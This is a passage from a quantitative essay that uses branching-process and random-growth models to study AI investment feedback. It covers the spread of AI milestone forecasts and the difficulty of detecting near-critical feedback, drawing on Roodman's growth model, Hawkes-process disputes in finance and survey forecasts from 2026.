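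The effective number of companies in an industry is one divided by the sum of their squared shares of spending. Suppose five companies each account for 14 per cent of AI investment and thousands of small ones account for the remaining 30 per cent. The sum is about 5 × 0.14² = 0.098, so the industry is as diversified as one with about ten equal companies. If each company's investment has independent shocks of 20 per cent a year, the total varies by about 6 per cent a year and, with constant shares, by about 28 per cent over 20 years. If the shocks instead have a correlation of 0.3, the total varies as much as it would with fewer than three equal companies whose shocks were independent.

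Modelling companies instead of projects answers the averaging objection but does not restore the original argument. The industry has few companies, as the simple model requires, but each can survive many failed projects. Their shocks come more from strategy, financing and politics than from the luck of single projects.

### What is left of the branching process

At industry scale, an ordinary random-growth model would do almost as well. Let total investment be X and multiply it each year by a random factor:

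X(next year) = m × X(this year).

This equation leaves out projects, successors and extinction, but it gives the same threshold at a mean log m of zero, the same factor of 3.2 after 20 years and the same gap between average and median. Afanasyev, Geiger and colleagues (2005), in *Criticality for branching processes in random environment*, prove a more general version of this result for critical processes. The random walk formed by adding up log m determines how a surviving process grows, and the finer details of reproduction contribute only a random factor that settles early. With 10,000 projects at the start, that factor would normally be within several per cent of one.

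In the random-growth model, a multiplier near one makes it uncertain whether the trend is up or down, but it doesn't widen the spread of outcomes. Shared shocks of the same size spread outcomes by a factor of 3.2 after 20 years whether the mean of log m is zero or 0.4. If log m has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of 0.26, growth adds up to μn after n years, while one standard deviation of luck is 0.26√n. Growth becomes the larger of the two after (0.26/μ)² years. That takes less than six months at μ = 0.4 but 27 years at μ = 0.05, during which a run of bad years could easily hide the upward trend.

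Outside funding keeps investment from drifting away indefinitely. In the earlier example, with ten new units per generation and a multiplier of 0.9, investment settles at 100 units. If the multiplier varies around 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.265, investment fluctuates around the same level with a standard deviation of 77. This model is also a growth equation with one term added, and it does not require counting offspring. The assumption of a steady inflow is optimistic, because a recession that frightens AI investors would probably reduce advertising profits as well.

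Branching theory is still needed for start-ups and new research ideas, which can die out through bad luck even in a good year. Shared shocks add to this risk. *The Critical Domain Size of Stochastic Population Models* (2016) finds that extinction is most likely when independent luck and shared shocks act together.

Shared shocks also change which lines survive. With a constant m = 1, a line's chance of surviving n generations falls like 1/n. When the mean of log m is zero and its variance is finite, Afanasyev and colleagues' result implies that the chance falls only like 1/√n, under mild conditions on the offspring distribution. The average multiplier is then above one, and a line that meets good years early can grow so large that independent bad luck is unlikely to end it. A successful AI company may therefore have survived because it started at the right time, and its founders' other decisions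 may have mattered less than they seem to in hindsight.

The distinction between reinvestment and outside funding is also worth keeping, because a random-growth model fitted to total spending cannot make it.

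## What a multiplier near one does to the spread of AI timelines

Shared shocks of a given size produce an equally wide range of AI investment levels whether the multiplier m is near one or far above it. But they produce a wider range of dates for reaching a given level when m is near one, because slower growth takes longer to make up a loss. If bad years leave investment at half its expected level, an industry growing by 84 per cent a year makes up the loss in 14 months, while one growing by 5 per cent a year needs 14 years.

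At a constant growth rate λ, investment grows by a factor of e^(λt) in t years. A tenfold rise therefore takes

T = L/λ, where L = ln 10 = 2.3.

Nobody knows how much investment a given AI milestone requires. To convert uncertainty about that amount into uncertainty about dates, we take the natural logarithm of the ratio between two estimates and divide by the annual growth rate, λ. If the estimates differ by a factor of ten, the predicted dates are 3.8 years apart at λ = 0.6, which is roughly how fast the four largest technology companies' capital spending has grown over the past year, and 46 years apart at λ = 0.05.

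A growth rate of 0.05 corresponds to m = 1.05 if money takes a year to return, or to about 1.10 if it takes two. At that rate, early luck, shared shocks and uncertainty about λ can each spread the possible dates of a milestone over decades. The examples below use invented growth rates.

### Luck in the first few projects

The size of a surviving research programme eventually settles into steady growth, multiplied by a random number W that reflects its early luck:

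size ≈ W × e^(λt).

Setting the size equal to a target N and solving for the time gives

T = (ln N − ln W)/λ.

W stops changing once the programme is large, so a lucky start moves the whole growth curve to an earlier date without changing its shape. Morris, Maclean and Black (2023), in *Computation of random time-shift distributions for stochastic population models*, show this with simulated epidemics that each start from one infected person in a population of a million. The epidemics that take off follow almost the same curve but peak at different times, depending on what happened to the first few cases. One can therefore solve the deterministic equations once and shift the solution by a random time, (ln W − ln E[W])/λ, instead of simulating every epidemic.

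In their simplest model, W follows an exponential distribution among the epidemics that survive. This is also approximately true of any branching process with finite variance and m slightly above one. The logarithm of an exponential variable has a standard deviation of π/√6 = 1.28, whatever the variable's average. The standard deviation of the arrival time is therefore 1.28/λ, which is about 2 years at λ = 0.6, 6 years at λ = 0.2 and 26 years at λ = 0.05.

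*Cancer recurrence times from a branching process model* (Avanzini and Antal, 2019) applies this result to the time a secondary tumour takes to grow from one cell to a detectable size. This time follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer tail on the late side. A larger detectable size increases the average time but leaves the spread unchanged, because the randomness that matters occurs early in the tumour's growth.

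Suppose a line of research starts with one project, projects last a year on average, and each leads to an average of 1.05 others, so that λ = 0.05. Among lines that survive, the median time to reach 10,000 projects is 131 years, and 90% take between 101 and 183 years. A forecast based on average growth alone would give 184 years. Surviving lines tend to get there sooner because the average includes the lines that died out. At any late date, the survivors are about 21 times as large as the average over all lines.

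Heavy-tailed outcomes roughly double the spread. With a tail index α of 1.5, as in the earlier example, the standard deviation near the threshold is about 2.7/λ, or 55 years at λ = 0.05, instead of 1.28/λ.

This uncertainty is much smaller when many lines survive, because W is then a sum of independent parts. With 100 surviving lines, the standard deviation of W is a tenth of its average, and the arrival time has a standard deviation of 0.1/0.05 = 2 years. For an industry that starts with 10,000 projects, Poisson offspring and one generation a year, the standard deviation of the arrival time is about 11 months at m = 1.05. It is ten years at m = 1.01, but tenfold growth then takes 231 years on average. Early luck can greatly change when one start-up or one new idea becomes important, but it hardly affects the industry's total investment. It could still affect the timing of an AI milestone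 that depends on a single new line of research.

### Good years and bad years

Shared shocks do not average out across projects, and they continue for as long as the industry grows. Let the logarithm of investment rise by μ a year on average, with a standard deviation of s in each year. Two facts then give the spread of arrival times:

- After T years, the expected rise in the logarithm is μ times the expected value of T. On arrival the logarithm has risen by exactly L, so E[T] = L/μ.
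- The squared deviation from the trend averages s² per year. On arrival the deviation is L − μT, so the average of (L − μT)² is s²E[T].

Since L = μE[T], the average of (L − μT)² equals μ² times the variance of T. Therefore

Var(T) = Ls²/μ³.

The full distribution of T is called the inverse Gaussian. For a tenfold rise and s = 0.26, the figure from the earlier example of good and bad years, it gives the following arrival times in years:

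| μ | Mean | Standard deviation | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 11.5 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 10.7 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 46 | 35 | 15 | 36 | 90 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 29 | 172 | 5,000 |

When μ falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the mean quadruples and the standard deviation grows eightfold. Slower growth gives shocks more time to accumulate, and the industry then takes longer to make up for the bad ones.

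At μ = 0, investment eventually rises tenfold in every history, but some waits are so long that the average is infinite. When μ is below zero, some histories never reach a tenfold rise, and their share grows quickly as μ falls. A run of good years still produces a tenfold rise in about half of all histories at μ = −0.01, but in only 3 per cent at μ = −0.05.

Shared shocks, unlike early luck, make the timing of distant milestones less certain than that of near ones. At μ = 0.05, a thousandfold rise takes 138 years on average, with a standard deviation of 61 years.

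### Not knowing the growth rate

Even without luck or shocks, dates are hard to predict if the growth rate, λ, is unknown. At λ = 0.6, an error of 0.01 in λ moves the date of a tenfold rise by about three weeks. At λ = 0.05, the same error changes the time to a tenfold rise from 46 years to 38 or 58.

The problem is worse if zero growth is a real possibility. It is for the investment loop without outside funding, because the rough estimate from Google Cloud ranged from m = 0.68 to m = 2.05. Suppose λ is equally likely to have any value between −0.05 and 0.15. There is then a 25 per cent chance that λ is zero or less and investment never rises tenfold. The chance that investment rises tenfold is 25 per cent within 23 years and 50 per cent within 46 years.

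The wait is longer than t years, but not endless, if λ is between zero and L/t. For large t, the probability of this is approximately

p₀L/t,

where p₀ is the probability density of λ at zero. In the example p₀ is 5, so the probability is 11.5/t. There is an 11.5 per cent chance of waiting more than a hundred years and a 1.2 per cent chance of waiting more than a thousand, in addition to the 25 per cent chance that the rise never comes.

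With a tail proportional to 1/t, the mean wait is infinite even if we exclude the histories in which the rise never comes. Waits of 100 to 200 years add 8 years to the mean, waits of 200 to 400 years add another 8, and each further doubling adds 8 more. The median, however, is 46 years. A forecaster can therefore give a median or the probability of arrival by a certain date, but not a meaningful average date.

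All of this comes from growth rates close to zero. If λ were equally likely to be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.15, the mean time to the rise would be 25 years, and the rise would certainly come within 46 years.

### If the multiplier does not stay near one

The calculations so far hold the growth rate constant, perhaps for decades. This is the main weakness of the argument, because better AI may earn more per dollar and raise m, while expensive chips and a shortage of good projects may lower it. Suppose the growth rate starts at λ₀ and rises by ρ each year. After t years the logarithm of investment has risen by λ₀t + ρt²/2. Setting this equal to L and solving gives

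T = (√(λ₀² + 2ρL) − λ₀)/ρ.

| Initial growth rate λ₀ | Tenfold rise at constant growth | Tenfold rise if growth rises by 0.01 a year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | never | 27 years |
| 0 | never | 21 years |
| 0.05 | 46 years | 17 years |
| 0.15 | 15 years | 11 years |

Arrival times that ranged from 15 years to never now range from 11 to 27 years, and their mean is finite. The industry whose growth rate started at zero is growing at a rate of 0.21 by the time it reaches its target, so it quickly makes up for its slow start. An error of 0.01 in its initial growth rate moves its arrival date by only about a year. Shared shocks with s = 0.26 spread its arrival times by five or six years, compared with 35 years at a constant growth rate of 0.05.

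The improvement depends on how fast the growth rate rises. At ρ = 0.001, an industry that starts with no growth takes 68 years, and an error of 0.01 moves the date by about ten years. The mean wait can also become infinite again if ρ is uncertain. An industry that starts at λ₀ = −0.05 shrinks at first and takes 0.1/ρ years to return to its original size, so if ρ could be arbitrarily close to zero, the probability of a very long wait again falls only like 1/t.

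A falling growth rate can make dates very uncertain even for an industry that is now growing fast. Suppose growth starts at 0.6. If it falls by 0.07 a year, investment rises tenfold in 5.8 years. If it falls by 0.08 a year, investment peaks at 9.5 times its initial level and never reaches ten. The growth rate as investment nears the required level therefore matters most. Slow growth at that stage can delay the milestone by decades or prevent it, while passing through m = 1 early on can have little effect on the date.

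Burtsev's scenarios for the research loop also have changing growth rates, and they place superintelligence between 5 and 96 years away. However, the scenarios include no random shocks, and their range comes from different assumptions about the strength of feedback.

### Accelerating growth in world history

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits a random model with a changing growth rate to real data. Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, uses estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) going back to 10,000 BCE. If Y is world output, its average path follows

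dY/dt = sY^(1 + B) + δY.

The first term is reinvestment and the second is depreciation, since δ is negative. The model adds random shocks at every moment. Growth would be exponential if B were zero, but when B is above zero the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. B therefore measures acceleration, not the reinvestment multiplier m.

Roodman chooses the form of the shocks so that the equation has an exact solution. X = Y^(−B) then follows a version of Feller's diffusion, the equation for large, nearly critical branching processes, with a constant added to its average growth. When X reaches zero, which would mean extinction in Feller's population model, Y becomes infinite, which is an economic explosion in Roodman's model.

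He then chooses the values of s, B, δ and the size of the shocks that make the recorded history most probable, with the probability of each observation conditional on the one before it. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of world output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. Starting from output in 2019, the median date at which Y becomes infinite is 2047.

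*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman's account for general readers, gives this date a 95 per cent range of plus or minus 16 years. The range covers only uncertainty about the median. The dates of individual simulated explosions would spread further because of random shocks after 2019.

In Roodman's simulations, the date of an explosion is much less predictable when growth is slow. Twenty simulated histories start in 10,000 BCE, when output was growing extremely slowly. One explodes by 3000 BCE, and others still have not by 5000 CE. All twenty follow the same equation, so chance alone moves the date by thousands of years. Starting from 2019, with output doubling in about two decades, the model gives a probability of only 10⁻⁶⁹ that no explosion ever comes, assuming the equation is correct.

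Some choices of data change the forecast date. Adding rough estimates back to a million years BCE moves the median to 2041, or to 2060 if the data after 1950 are yearly instead of once a decade. Allowing for systematic errors in the ancient figures moves the preferred date by only three or four years. With data that end in 2000, one set of historical estimates gives a median of 2031 and another gives 2022, which has already passed.

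In the version that starts a million years ago and uses yearly data after 1950, a history has a 98 per cent chance of never exploding. Either humanity was very lucky to get this far, or the model is wrong about the distant past. Roodman considers both explanations and says the model is surely incomplete. It does not separate population from income, for instance, so it cannot represent the long period when extra output fed more people without making them richer.

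More recent history gives a better test. Roodman fits the model to the data before a given date and compares its predictions with what happened next. World output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. It was again above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913, even though each new fit included the earlier growth. Since 1990, four values in a row have been low. Independent shocks would rarely produce such runs. If good and bad conditions last longer than the model assumes, its spread of future dates is too narrow.

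Roodman does not expect output to become infinite. New technologies take time to spread, and that delay is enough to keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. In another version of the model, growth uses up natural resources and the explosion turns into a collapse. He takes the infinities as evidence that long-run growth is unstable, and considers AI the most plausible cause of another acceleration.

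### The doomsday that did not come

An earlier forecast of this kind has already failed. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. They assumed that people who can communicate help one another survive, so that a larger population grows at a faster rate. Their equation was

population = 179 billion/(2026.87 − year)^0.99.

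The formula matched the data with a typical error of about 7 per cent. It gives an infinite population when the bracket reaches zero, which von Foerster and his coauthors dated to Friday, 13 November 2026. They calculated that even Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years. Their warning about population growth was serious, but they may not have meant the date seriously, and Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population.

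The predicted date passed last month. The formula gives 23 billion people for 2019, about three times the actual number, yet it had worked well for decades. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still above the formula's curve in 1994, halfway between publication and the predicted date. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, an online explanation of the model, the population fell clearly below it only around 2000. The population growth rate had peaked in 1968, so anyone who checked only the total would have missed the change for about thirty years.

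Von Foerster and colleagues gave their date a margin of 5.5 years, which covered errors in the fitted numbers but not the possibility that growth would stop following the equation. Roodman's margin of 16 years has the same limitation. When he fits his model to population data that include the decades of falling birth rates, the median date at which it reaches infinity moves to 2175.

### The spread of current AI forecasts

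Forecasts of AI milestones made in 2026 still differ by years or decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when companies will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which the leading AI developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid 2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030.

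A large part of their model is the arrival-time formula in another form. The remaining time is the number of doublings still needed multiplied by the time each takes. A doubling means that AI can complete software tasks twice as long, measured in human working time. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which by itself shortens the wait by 27 per cent. He also lowered the task length required for an automated coder from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace.

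A four-month doubling time corresponds to λ = 2.1, far from zero. Moderate changes in the inputs therefore move the date by months or a few years, in either direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) records that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Their group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

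The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of prediction) about similar milestones. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, includes two questions about the same measure of task length: how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, and when that length would reach eight hours.

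| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The groups almost agreed about the near future, but their dates for reaching eight hours differ by up to nine years. The public's date implies growth of roughly 10 per cent a year from three hours. The same rise would take about six months if the doubling time were four months. This comparison is crude because the medians for the two questions may come from different people. But such small differences in the starting level cannot produce a nine-year gap, so most of the disagreement must be about growth after 2026.

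The institute also asked about a broader milestone, at which AI outperforms very good professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The median superforecaster gave an 80 per cent chance that this will happen this century and, if it does, a median year of 2047. A mean date would have no clear meaning here either, because it would depend on how long AI takes to reach the milestone in the remaining 20 per cent of cases.

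The range of forecasters' medians understates the total uncertainty because each forecaster is also unsure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement between experts. This finding covers all the panel's questions, not only those about dates.

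Near-critical growth would produce wide forecasts with a long tail and some probability that the milestone never comes. Existing forecasts have some of these features, but there are simpler explanations, such as which milestone a survey asks about and how it words the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares two questions from the same survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires companies to put the machines to use. Different wordings of the same question can move the answer by another 10 to 15 years.

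Differences in definitions do not explain all of the spread in timelines. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still often reach very different conclusions. Some of them may disagree about how strongly AI progress feeds back into further progress, but this can't be checked from the forecasts, which do not include estimates of the reinvestment multiplier m.

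## Whether the approach of takeoff could be recognised in advance

Disagreements about AI timelines would be easier to settle if somebody could measure how strong the feedback is. Early warning of takeoff requires knowing whether the multiplier m is above one now, when it will cross one if it is below, and how fast takeoff will proceed afterwards. Knowing one of these helps little in estimating the others, because the pace also depends on the feedback delay and on the research loop, which m leaves out.

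### A century of yearly data

Take the simplest case, in which there is no outside funding and each generation lasts a year. Shared shocks move the logarithm of m by 0.26 a year, as in the earlier example of good and bad years. The average of n yearly values then has a standard error (the typical error of an estimate) of 0.26/√n. Suppose the true average of log m is 0.05. For that to lie two standard errors above zero, the threshold, we need

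n = (2 × 0.26/0.05)² = 108 years.

After 108 years, the measured average has only a 50 per cent chance of being at least two standard errors above zero, because random variation lowers it as often as it raises it. An 80 per cent chance takes about 218 years. If good or bad conditions last four years at a time, a 50 per cent chance takes 433 years instead of 108.

More frequent data alone do not help. With quarterly figures, average growth is 0.0125 per quarter and the shocks are 0.13, so we need 433 quarters, or again 108 years. If the feedback loop itself were faster, with m = 1.05 per quarter, investment would grow by about 0.2 a year in logarithms, and about seven years of data would be enough with the same yearly shocks.

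Predicting when m will cross one is harder, because it requires estimating the trend in m as well as its level. Suppose m is 0.9 and log m rises by 0.02 a year, so that m will cross one in about five years. A trend estimated from ten yearly observations has a standard error of 0.029, which is larger than the trend itself, so a forecaster could not be confident that m was even rising.

Someone who could trace the money from project to project would do much better. If 10,000 projects had an average of 1.05 successors each, with a variance of one, the standard error would be 0.01. One year of data would then be enough to establish that m was above one that year, although the next year might still be a bad one. But it is hard to know which investments each project caused. Seismologists have the same problem with earthquakes, as do financial economists with trades, and both fields use a standard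 tool to address it.

### Events that trigger events

A Hawkes process is a branching process in continuous time. Events arrive from outside at a background rate μ, and each event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

rate at time t = μ + m × (sum of g(t − tᵢ) over all past events).

Here tᵢ is the time of a past event, and g(u) describes how its successors are spread over the delay u, as in the delay equation for investment. Each event triggers m others on average, where m is the branching ratio. The background events correspond to outside funding. If m is below one and μ is constant, earlier events trigger a fraction m of all events.

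Researchers usually know only the times of the events. They estimate μ, m and g by finding the values that make those times most probable, so in practice their evidence for feedback is that events come in bursts. Anything else that produces bursts can be mistaken for feedback.

The closer m is to one, the more data it takes to detect that m is above one. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, finds that the chance of detecting such a period depends on m − 1 multiplied by the square root of the number of events whose successors had time to appear. With Poisson offspring, a gap of two standard errors between m and one requires roughly 44 such events at m = 1.35 and 1,700 at m = 1.05.

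Estimating m from the growth curve is unreliable when m is only slightly above one. In one of Sornette's simulations m is 1.10, but the slope of the curve at three points in the same growth period gives estimates of 1.41, 1.21 and 1.32. When m is 1.40, the three estimates are between 1.37 and 1.40.

A similar limit applies just below the threshold, where the distance 1 − m determines how much activity each outside event eventually leads to. *Learning the exogenous rate but not the distance to criticality* (Herrera-Marín, 2026) gives the information about that distance as roughly the number of events multiplied by (1 − m)². A million events give 10,000 at m = 0.9 but only one at m = 0.999, which is too little to tell whether an outside event leads to a total of 1,000 events or 2,000.

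### The dispute over financial markets

The longest argument about whether a real system is near-critical concerns share prices. Filimonov and Sornette started it with *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012), which estimates what share of price changes are reactions to earlier price changes rather than to news. They fitted a Hawkes process to 10- to 30-minute windows of price data from 1998 to 2010 for E-mini S&P 500 futures, which are heavily traded contracts on an American share index. The branching ratio rose from about 0.25 to about 0.65 over the period, and they attributed the rise to automated trading.

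*Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud, 2013) studied the same contract from 1998 to 2011 and found a ratio close to one throughout. It used two-month periods and let the influence of an event fade as a power law, which allows for much slower reactions. To explain the earlier result, Hardiman and colleagues simulated a market with a ratio of exactly one in which reaction times shortened over time. When they analysed it in 30-minute windows and assumed that influence fades quickly, the estimate was below one and rising, as in the 2012 paper. Short windows miss slow feedback, and as trading got faster, more of the feedback fell inside the window.

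Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that two-month periods mix busy days with quiet ones. They simulated a market with no feedback, in which events arrived at random and only the daily rate varied, following the real data. The estimated ratio was close to one for almost the whole period, although the true value was zero. They also joined two simulated records, each with a ratio of 0.5, and found that a 40 per cent difference in the background rate raised the estimate to 0.9. The usual check of model fit did not reveal the error.

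They also give a real example from 18 September 2007, when the Federal Reserve announced an interest rate of 4.75 per cent, investors had expected 5 per cent, and price changes surged. Hardiman and colleagues had corrected for the time of day using an average day, so their method counted much of this surge as feedback.

Hardiman and Bouchaud answered with a simpler estimate that needs no assumption about how influence fades. In Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, they count the events in windows of equal length and calculate

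m ≈ 1 − √(mean count/variance of the counts).

The estimate of m is 0 when the variance equals the mean, as it does for independent events, and 0.9 when the variance is a hundred times the mean. For 2010 it approaches one as the windows get longer. This method deals with the choice of influence curve but not with Filimonov and Sornette's main objection, because a changing background rate also raises the variance. Hardiman and Bouchaud accept that the estimate counts slow variation as feedback in their longest windows, and that the ratio is one only if markets follow a Hawkes process exactly.

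Later studies let the background rate change and mostly found lower ratios. Omi, Hirata and Aihara (2017), in *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate*, analysed 122 trading sessions of Japanese share index futures and estimated a ratio of 0.41. On 28 April 2016 the Bank of Japan disappointed investors by leaving its policy unchanged. The estimate for that session was 0.91 when the background trend could change only every two hours or so, and 0.48 when it could change quickly enough to follow the news. Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette (2019), in *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality*, rejected a ratio of one for the markets they studied. Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, also rejected it, even with data spanning months, and found that assuming a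 constant background rate can raise the estimate by up to 0.3. Unlike Omi and colleagues, Sornette was a party to the dispute.

So the evidence that markets are critical is weak. But the low estimates are reliable only for fast feedback, because a flexible background can also absorb real feedback that is slow. *Event definition and the branching ratio* (2026) finds that bursts lasting minutes count as background if the model allows the background to change quickly and as feedback otherwise, and that the standard statistical criteria cannot distinguish between the two. *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) describes the general trade-off, in which slow feedback and background events can replace each other with almost no effect on the fit. The same problem applies to AI investment, where most of the feedback through revenue is slow.

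*Critical Hawkes Processes with Random Fertilities* (2026) also lists earthquakes, markets and networks of neurons as systems with estimates near one. *Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) applies Hardiman and Bouchaud's formula to company failures and gets about 0.99. Adjusting the data for the economic cycle barely changes the value, but when a recession bankrupts many firms at once, the formula counts that shared shock as one firm causing another to fail. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) advises treating a fitted value of exactly one as a sign of changing conditions, a wrong influence curve or numerical trouble.

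A boom followed by a slump can look critical too. Sornette simulated records with a branching ratio of 0.65, interrupted by a period at 1.35 that lasted eight times the average delay. The ratio averaged 0.79 over time, but a fit that assumed a constant ratio typically gave 0.96. An analyst who fitted one multiplier to a whole cycle of AI investment could overestimate it in the same way.

### Outside funding that looks like feedback

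No statistical method can tell from yearly totals alone how much AI investment comes from feedback and how much from outside funding. Suppose investment is 100, then 110, then 121. These totals could come from an m of 1.1 with no outside funding, or from an m of 0.8 with outside funding of 30 in the second year and 33 in the third.

An accidental loss of investment could distinguish the two cases. If a fire destroys a data centre and ten units of investment are lost, the next year's investment falls by eleven units in the first case and by eight in the second. Researchers could look for similar chance events, such as narrow local votes on whether to allow a data centre. However, a company that loses a vote may build elsewhere, so a blocked project is not necessarily lost investment. Rivals may also respond in ways that are hard to trace.

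Sornette's method tests whether a surge came from a temporary rise in the branching ratio or in the background rate. When only the background rate had changed, it wrongly detected feedback in fewer than 1 per cent of simulated cases. But the method works best when outside conditions change on a different timescale from the feedback, and a wrong assumption about the delay can make an outside surge look like feedback. Both limitations apply to AI investment, because data centres take years to pay back, advertising profits and interest rates change over the same few years, and nobody has measured the delay well.

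### Companies that outsiders cannot see

Much AI spending happens inside private companies, and seeing only part of the spending distorts the estimate of m even when conditions are steady. Suppose m is 1, so each dollar leads on average to another dollar of investment, half of it in companies that publish accounts and half in companies that do not. An analyst with only the published accounts can trace 50 cents of new investment to each dollar, and so estimates m at 0.5. The rest of the published investment resulted from spending the analyst cannot see, so it looks like outside funding.

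A similar problem arises in brain research, where electrodes record a few neurons out of millions. The usual estimate of m is the slope of a line that predicts activity in one generation from activity in the previous one. Random sampling adds noise, which flattens the slope. Wilting and Priesemann's solution, in *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems* (2016), is to predict activity two, three and more generations ahead as well. The slope at a distance of k generations is

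r(k) = b × mᵏ,

where b measures the flattening and is the same at every distance. Dividing one slope by the one before it removes b.

For example, suppose m is 0.95, offspring are Poisson, outside funding is steady, and an observer sees a random tenth of the projects in each generation. Then b is 0.53 and the first three slopes are 0.51, 0.48 and 0.46. The usual estimate of m would be the first slope, 0.51, but each slope is 95 per cent of the one before, which gives the correct value. In a simulated network of 10,000 units, the method worked even when only one unit was observed. *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data* (2022) also recommends it for epidemics, where many cases go unreported.

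The method is harder to apply to private company accounts because it needs a long record in which the visible part stays, on average, a constant share of the whole. AI investment has a short record, and its visible share jumps whenever a company such as Anthropic publishes a prospectus. Changes in outside input are also a problem. *Characterizing spreading dynamics of subsampled systems with non-stationary external input* (2020) deals with them by analysing repeated trials separately when their average activity differs, but the AI boom has happened only once.

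### Warning signs near the threshold

Ecologists and climate scientists look for signs that a system is close to a tipping point without estimating its equations. A system near the threshold recovers slowly from disturbances (critical slowing down), so disturbances pile up and the variance rises. A branching process with steady outside funding behaves this way, like the grant-funded programme described earlier. For shocks of a fixed size, the effect depends on m as follows:

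| m | Generations to lose half of a disturbance | Variance, relative to m = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

These signs are easy to miss in a short record. The correlation between successive generations equals m, but with 20 observations the standard error of the estimate is about 0.13 at m = 0.8 and 0.10 at m = 0.9. Detecting a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 at two standard errors would require about 220 generations before the rise and another 220 after it. A breakthrough that lifted m from 0.8 to 1.2 within a year would give no warning, because the signs appear only if m stays near one for a while.

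False alarms are just as likely. The variance of investment rises if credit markets become more volatile, whatever m is, and investment recovers from shocks more slowly if outside funding changes slowly. For example, if m is only 0.5, all shocks come through outside funding, and outside funding keeps 95 per cent of any disturbance from one generation to the next, then successive generations of investment have a correlation of 0.98, which could be mistaken for a sign that takeoff is near.

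The signs describe how a system returns to its normal level, but AI investment that grows by 84 per cent a year has no normal level to return to.

In the research loop, a laboratory's lucky lead should fade more slowly as Burtsev's reproduction number R approaches one, but nobody could detect this slowing in time to use it as a warning. With his starting values, the lead takes 21 years to halve at R = 0.6 and 86 years at R = 0.9.

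In one apparent success, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) estimated the branching ratio every few minutes and found signs of instability before the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Hardiman and Bouchaud reproduced the estimates for that day with their simpler formula. That confirms the calculation, but one crash is little evidence of how often the same signal appears on days without a crash.

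### What earthquake models can forecast

Some prediction is possible despite uncertainty about the threshold, as seismologists' useful short-term forecasts show. Their aftershock model is a Hawkes process in which larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks. According to Sornette, detailed fits for California give branching ratios of up to about 1.2 in several regions. Values above one can only be temporary, and missing earthquakes in the records may have distorted the estimates.

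In *Predictability in the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence model of interacting triggered seismicity*, Helmstetter and Sornette (2003) tested how useful such forecasts can be by simulating long earthquake records and issuing an alarm whenever the model's expected rate of earthquakes was unusually high. Alarms covering 1 per cent of the time caught about 21 per cent of earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more, compared with about 1 per cent for alarms at random times. Catching a larger share took disproportionately more alarm time, because many large earthquakes had no connection with recent activity. The test conditions were favourable because the same model produced both the earthquakes and the forecasts.

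Near-term investment is predictable for a similar reason. Starting from 100 units without outside funding, someone who believes m is 0.95 expects 95 units in the next generation, and someone who believes it is 1.05 expects 105. Their forecasts differ by only about 10 per cent, even though they disagree about whether the loop can sustain itself. After 14 generations, they expect 49 and 198 units. Orders already placed for chips and turbines make near-term investment even more predictable. New ideas and political shocks that are unrelated to the recent level of activity cannot be forecast from it.

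### What to measure instead

Researchers could closely date when the average number of people each patient infected fell below one in South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak. Sornette's analysis groups patients by when they fell ill and estimates how many people each group infected. Patients in one group, who caught the virus in hospitals, passed it to about 3.9 people each. From 28 May onwards the average was below one, although daily cases had not yet peaked. The standard indicator, which counts new infections on the day they occur, fell below one about two weeks later. In real time, the analysis would have been only a few days ahead of that indicator.

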